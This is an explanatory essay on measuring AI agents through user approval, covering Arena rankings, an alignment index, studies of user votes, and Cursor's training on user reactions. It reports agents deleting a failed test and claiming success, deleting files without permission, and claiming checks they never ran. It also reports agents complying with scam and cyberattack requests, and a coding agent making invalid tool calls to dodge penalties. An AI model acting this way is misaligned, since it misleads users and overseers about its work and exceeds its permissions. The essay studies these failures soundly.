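Random assignment gives every model a similar mix of users, but it doesn't make those users better judges. An agent that hides its mistakes well can still earn more approvals than an equally accurate agent that admits them. Wen and colleagues found a similar problem in their RLHF experiment, where people approved more of the model's wrong answers after it was trained.

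Missing feedback can distort the results too. Two agents might each succeed at 70 of 100 tasks. Half of the first agent's users rate it, giving it 35 approvals and 15 disapprovals, or 70 percent approval. The second agent is so friendly that most of its disappointed users leave without rating it. It gets 35 approvals and 5 disapprovals, or 88 percent approval. Assigning users to agents at random cannot correct this, because the agent's manner affects who gives feedback.

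An agent can also win praise through its manner. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to flattering advice, and users might similarly be less likely to complain about an agent that apologizes warmly. Arena could measure this by having specialists check a random sample of tasks that users marked as done. Its factuality ranking uses a similar method, based on checking claims in answers that people have already voted on.

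Some of the work in Arena's sessions looks more finished than it is. When users asked for several things at once, agents usually addressed them all, and when they failed, they typically left one incomplete. Less often, an agent presented the incomplete work as complete, which Arena calls "bluffing".

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organization Transluce, Zhang (2026) looked for this behavior in 8,600 real coding sessions. In about 2 percent of them, the agent severely oversold its success. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported "Integration Tests Converted" with a check mark. A user who read only that report would have had good reason to approve the work.

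Users watch agents fairly closely. Arena's *Empowering Users to Get More Done With Agent Mode* reported that after their first message, twice as many users tightened their control of the agent as loosened it. They probably catch many visible mistakes this way, but they can't correct a deleted test if they don't know it is gone.

### Looking for failures in the record

In October 2026 Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which covers 27 models and 90,000 real agent sessions. It measures three kinds of failure directly, so a session can count against a model even if the user was happy:

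| Failure | Arena's definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized action | Going beyond the user's request or permissions | Deleting files without permission |
| False attribution | Attributing something to the user that the evidence contradicts | Saying that the user approved a purchase when they had not |
| Deceptive completion | Claiming that an unfinished task is complete | Reporting a finished table with two regions missing |

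(The purchase and the table are invented examples.)

Arena reported that newer models did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers. Even leading models deleted files without permission and claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. According to IT之家, several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary ranking, while Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Opus 5.5 and a later version of Fable took the top two places for coding in November, so the agents that users react to most favorably are not necessarily the ones that best respect users' instructions.

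If Arena divided the sessions evenly, each model had about 3,300. For a failure that occurs in 2 percent of sessions, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. That is small enough to distinguish a model that fails twice as often, but too large to rank models that are nearly tied.

These measures depend less on the user's expertise, but someone still has to interpret the request. If a user asks an agent to "clean up this folder", reviewers may disagree about whether it should delete duplicates without asking first.

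Users can also supply realistic tests without judging the results. For its first agent safety ranking, published on December 3, Arena selected 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations, according to 凤凰网's *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026). The requests involved cyberattacks, scams and invasions of privacy. Arena ran each request five times on each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection, and had other models grade the results.

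On average, the agents complied in about 15 percent of runs. The rate ranged from 3.6 percent for Inkling 2 Small, made by the American company Thinking Machines, to 44.2 percent for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Agents that began by using a tool complied 26.9 percent of the time, compared with 2.1 percent for those that began by replying in words.

Repeating a request made compliance more likely. MiniMax's model complied with 68.3 percent of the requests at least once in five attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been about 95 percent, so the model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others. Rewarding user approval would be harmful here, because a person who asks for help with a scam will be pleased to get it. The test was a preview and did not include closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, or any follow-up messages from real users.

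### Votes on finished work

Some researchers still ask users to compare the work of two agents. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this for data analysis in *DSArena*. Users uploaded their own data and a question, then compared two complete reports without knowing which models had produced them. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 ranked first, winning 88.5 percent of its contests.

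When users gave reasons for their votes, they cited completeness 61 percent of the time, accuracy 48 percent and better charts 32 percent. After accounting for which models were competing and for other features of the reports, Sun and colleagues found that users favored agents that worked longer and reports with more figures and tables. Word count had no clear independent effect.

The preference for longer work may be partly an illusion, because people who gave up on a slow agent could not compare its finished report with the other agent's. When users stopped one agent after the other had finished, they did so within ten minutes 81 percent of the time.

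Sun and colleagues then had three AI judges compare 500 of the same pairs of reports. Each judge agreed with the users about two-thirds of the time. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct:

| Who chose | Chose the more correct report |
|---|---|
| Users | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.4% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 78.4% |

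One pair of reports analyzed survival data, in which some people's outcomes are still unknown when a study ends. All three judges preferred the report from GPT-5.6 Terra. Two explained that it allowed for those unknown outcomes and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same. Someone without statistical training could easily miss both points. The user preferred the other report, which had stronger charts.

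This comparison favors the AI judges, because they also decided which report was more correct. The users' 40.5 percent is only 15 of 37 choices, and its margin of error runs from roughly 25 to 56 percent, so it is consistent with choosing at random. Statisticians would have to check the 37 pairs to show how often the users were actually wrong. The judges also gave more credit than users did to agents that made many tool calls, but more tool calls don't necessarily make an analysis better.

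Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Agent Arena*, reached a more favorable conclusion about users. They collected 2,201 votes on 12 agents that operate a computer, running the two agents in each comparison on matching cloud machines. Correctness influenced users' choices most. When agents completed about as much of the task, users preferred those that interacted well with them and corrected their own mistakes. Two of Arena's founders, Chiang and Ion Stoica, were on the team, so it had some stake in the value of votes.

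The two studies' results may differ because mistakes are easier to see in some tasks than in others. A user can check whether an agent put a file in the right folder, but a faulty statistical assumption may not be visible in a chart. Wang and colleagues also found that their ranking of agents was very different from those of fixed benchmarks. This could mean that the benchmarks miss things users care about, such as how an agent handles an ambiguous instruction. The difference alone doesn't show which ranking better predicts success at work.

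### Training on what users keep

Developers can also train on what users do with an agent's work. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has done this with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. In an example that the company gave in September 2025, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the average reward for making a suggestion is:

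0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore benefits from making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 percent. At 40 percent, its average reward for a suggestion would be 0.15. At 10 percent, the average would be -0.15, so making no suggestion would be better. Cursor reported that the new version of Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate.

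In March 2026 Cursor described using a similar method to train Composer, its coding agent, on live use, with a new version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, users kept Composer's edits about 2 percent more often and sent about 3 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These gains are small, and Cursor, which sells Composer, measured them itself.

Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor had been discarding attempts with invalid tool calls, so the agent learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because users couldn't reject code it hadn't written. Its editing rate fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

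Cursor has an advantage over most companies that train on user reactions, because its users are programmers, who can run the code and often understand it. They also know whether they wanted the edit, which a verifiable reward such as a passing test can't show. Whether an edit stays in the code is better evidence than an immediate click, since the programmer has had time to find mistakes. But a bug that nobody notices also stays in the code, and the model is rewarded for it.

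Frequent retraining lets a company correct a bad reward within hours, but gives it little time to notice harm that takes longer to appear. Users in OpenAI's A/B tests liked the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and a coding agent could similarly learn to write code that programmers accept today but struggle to maintain a year later.
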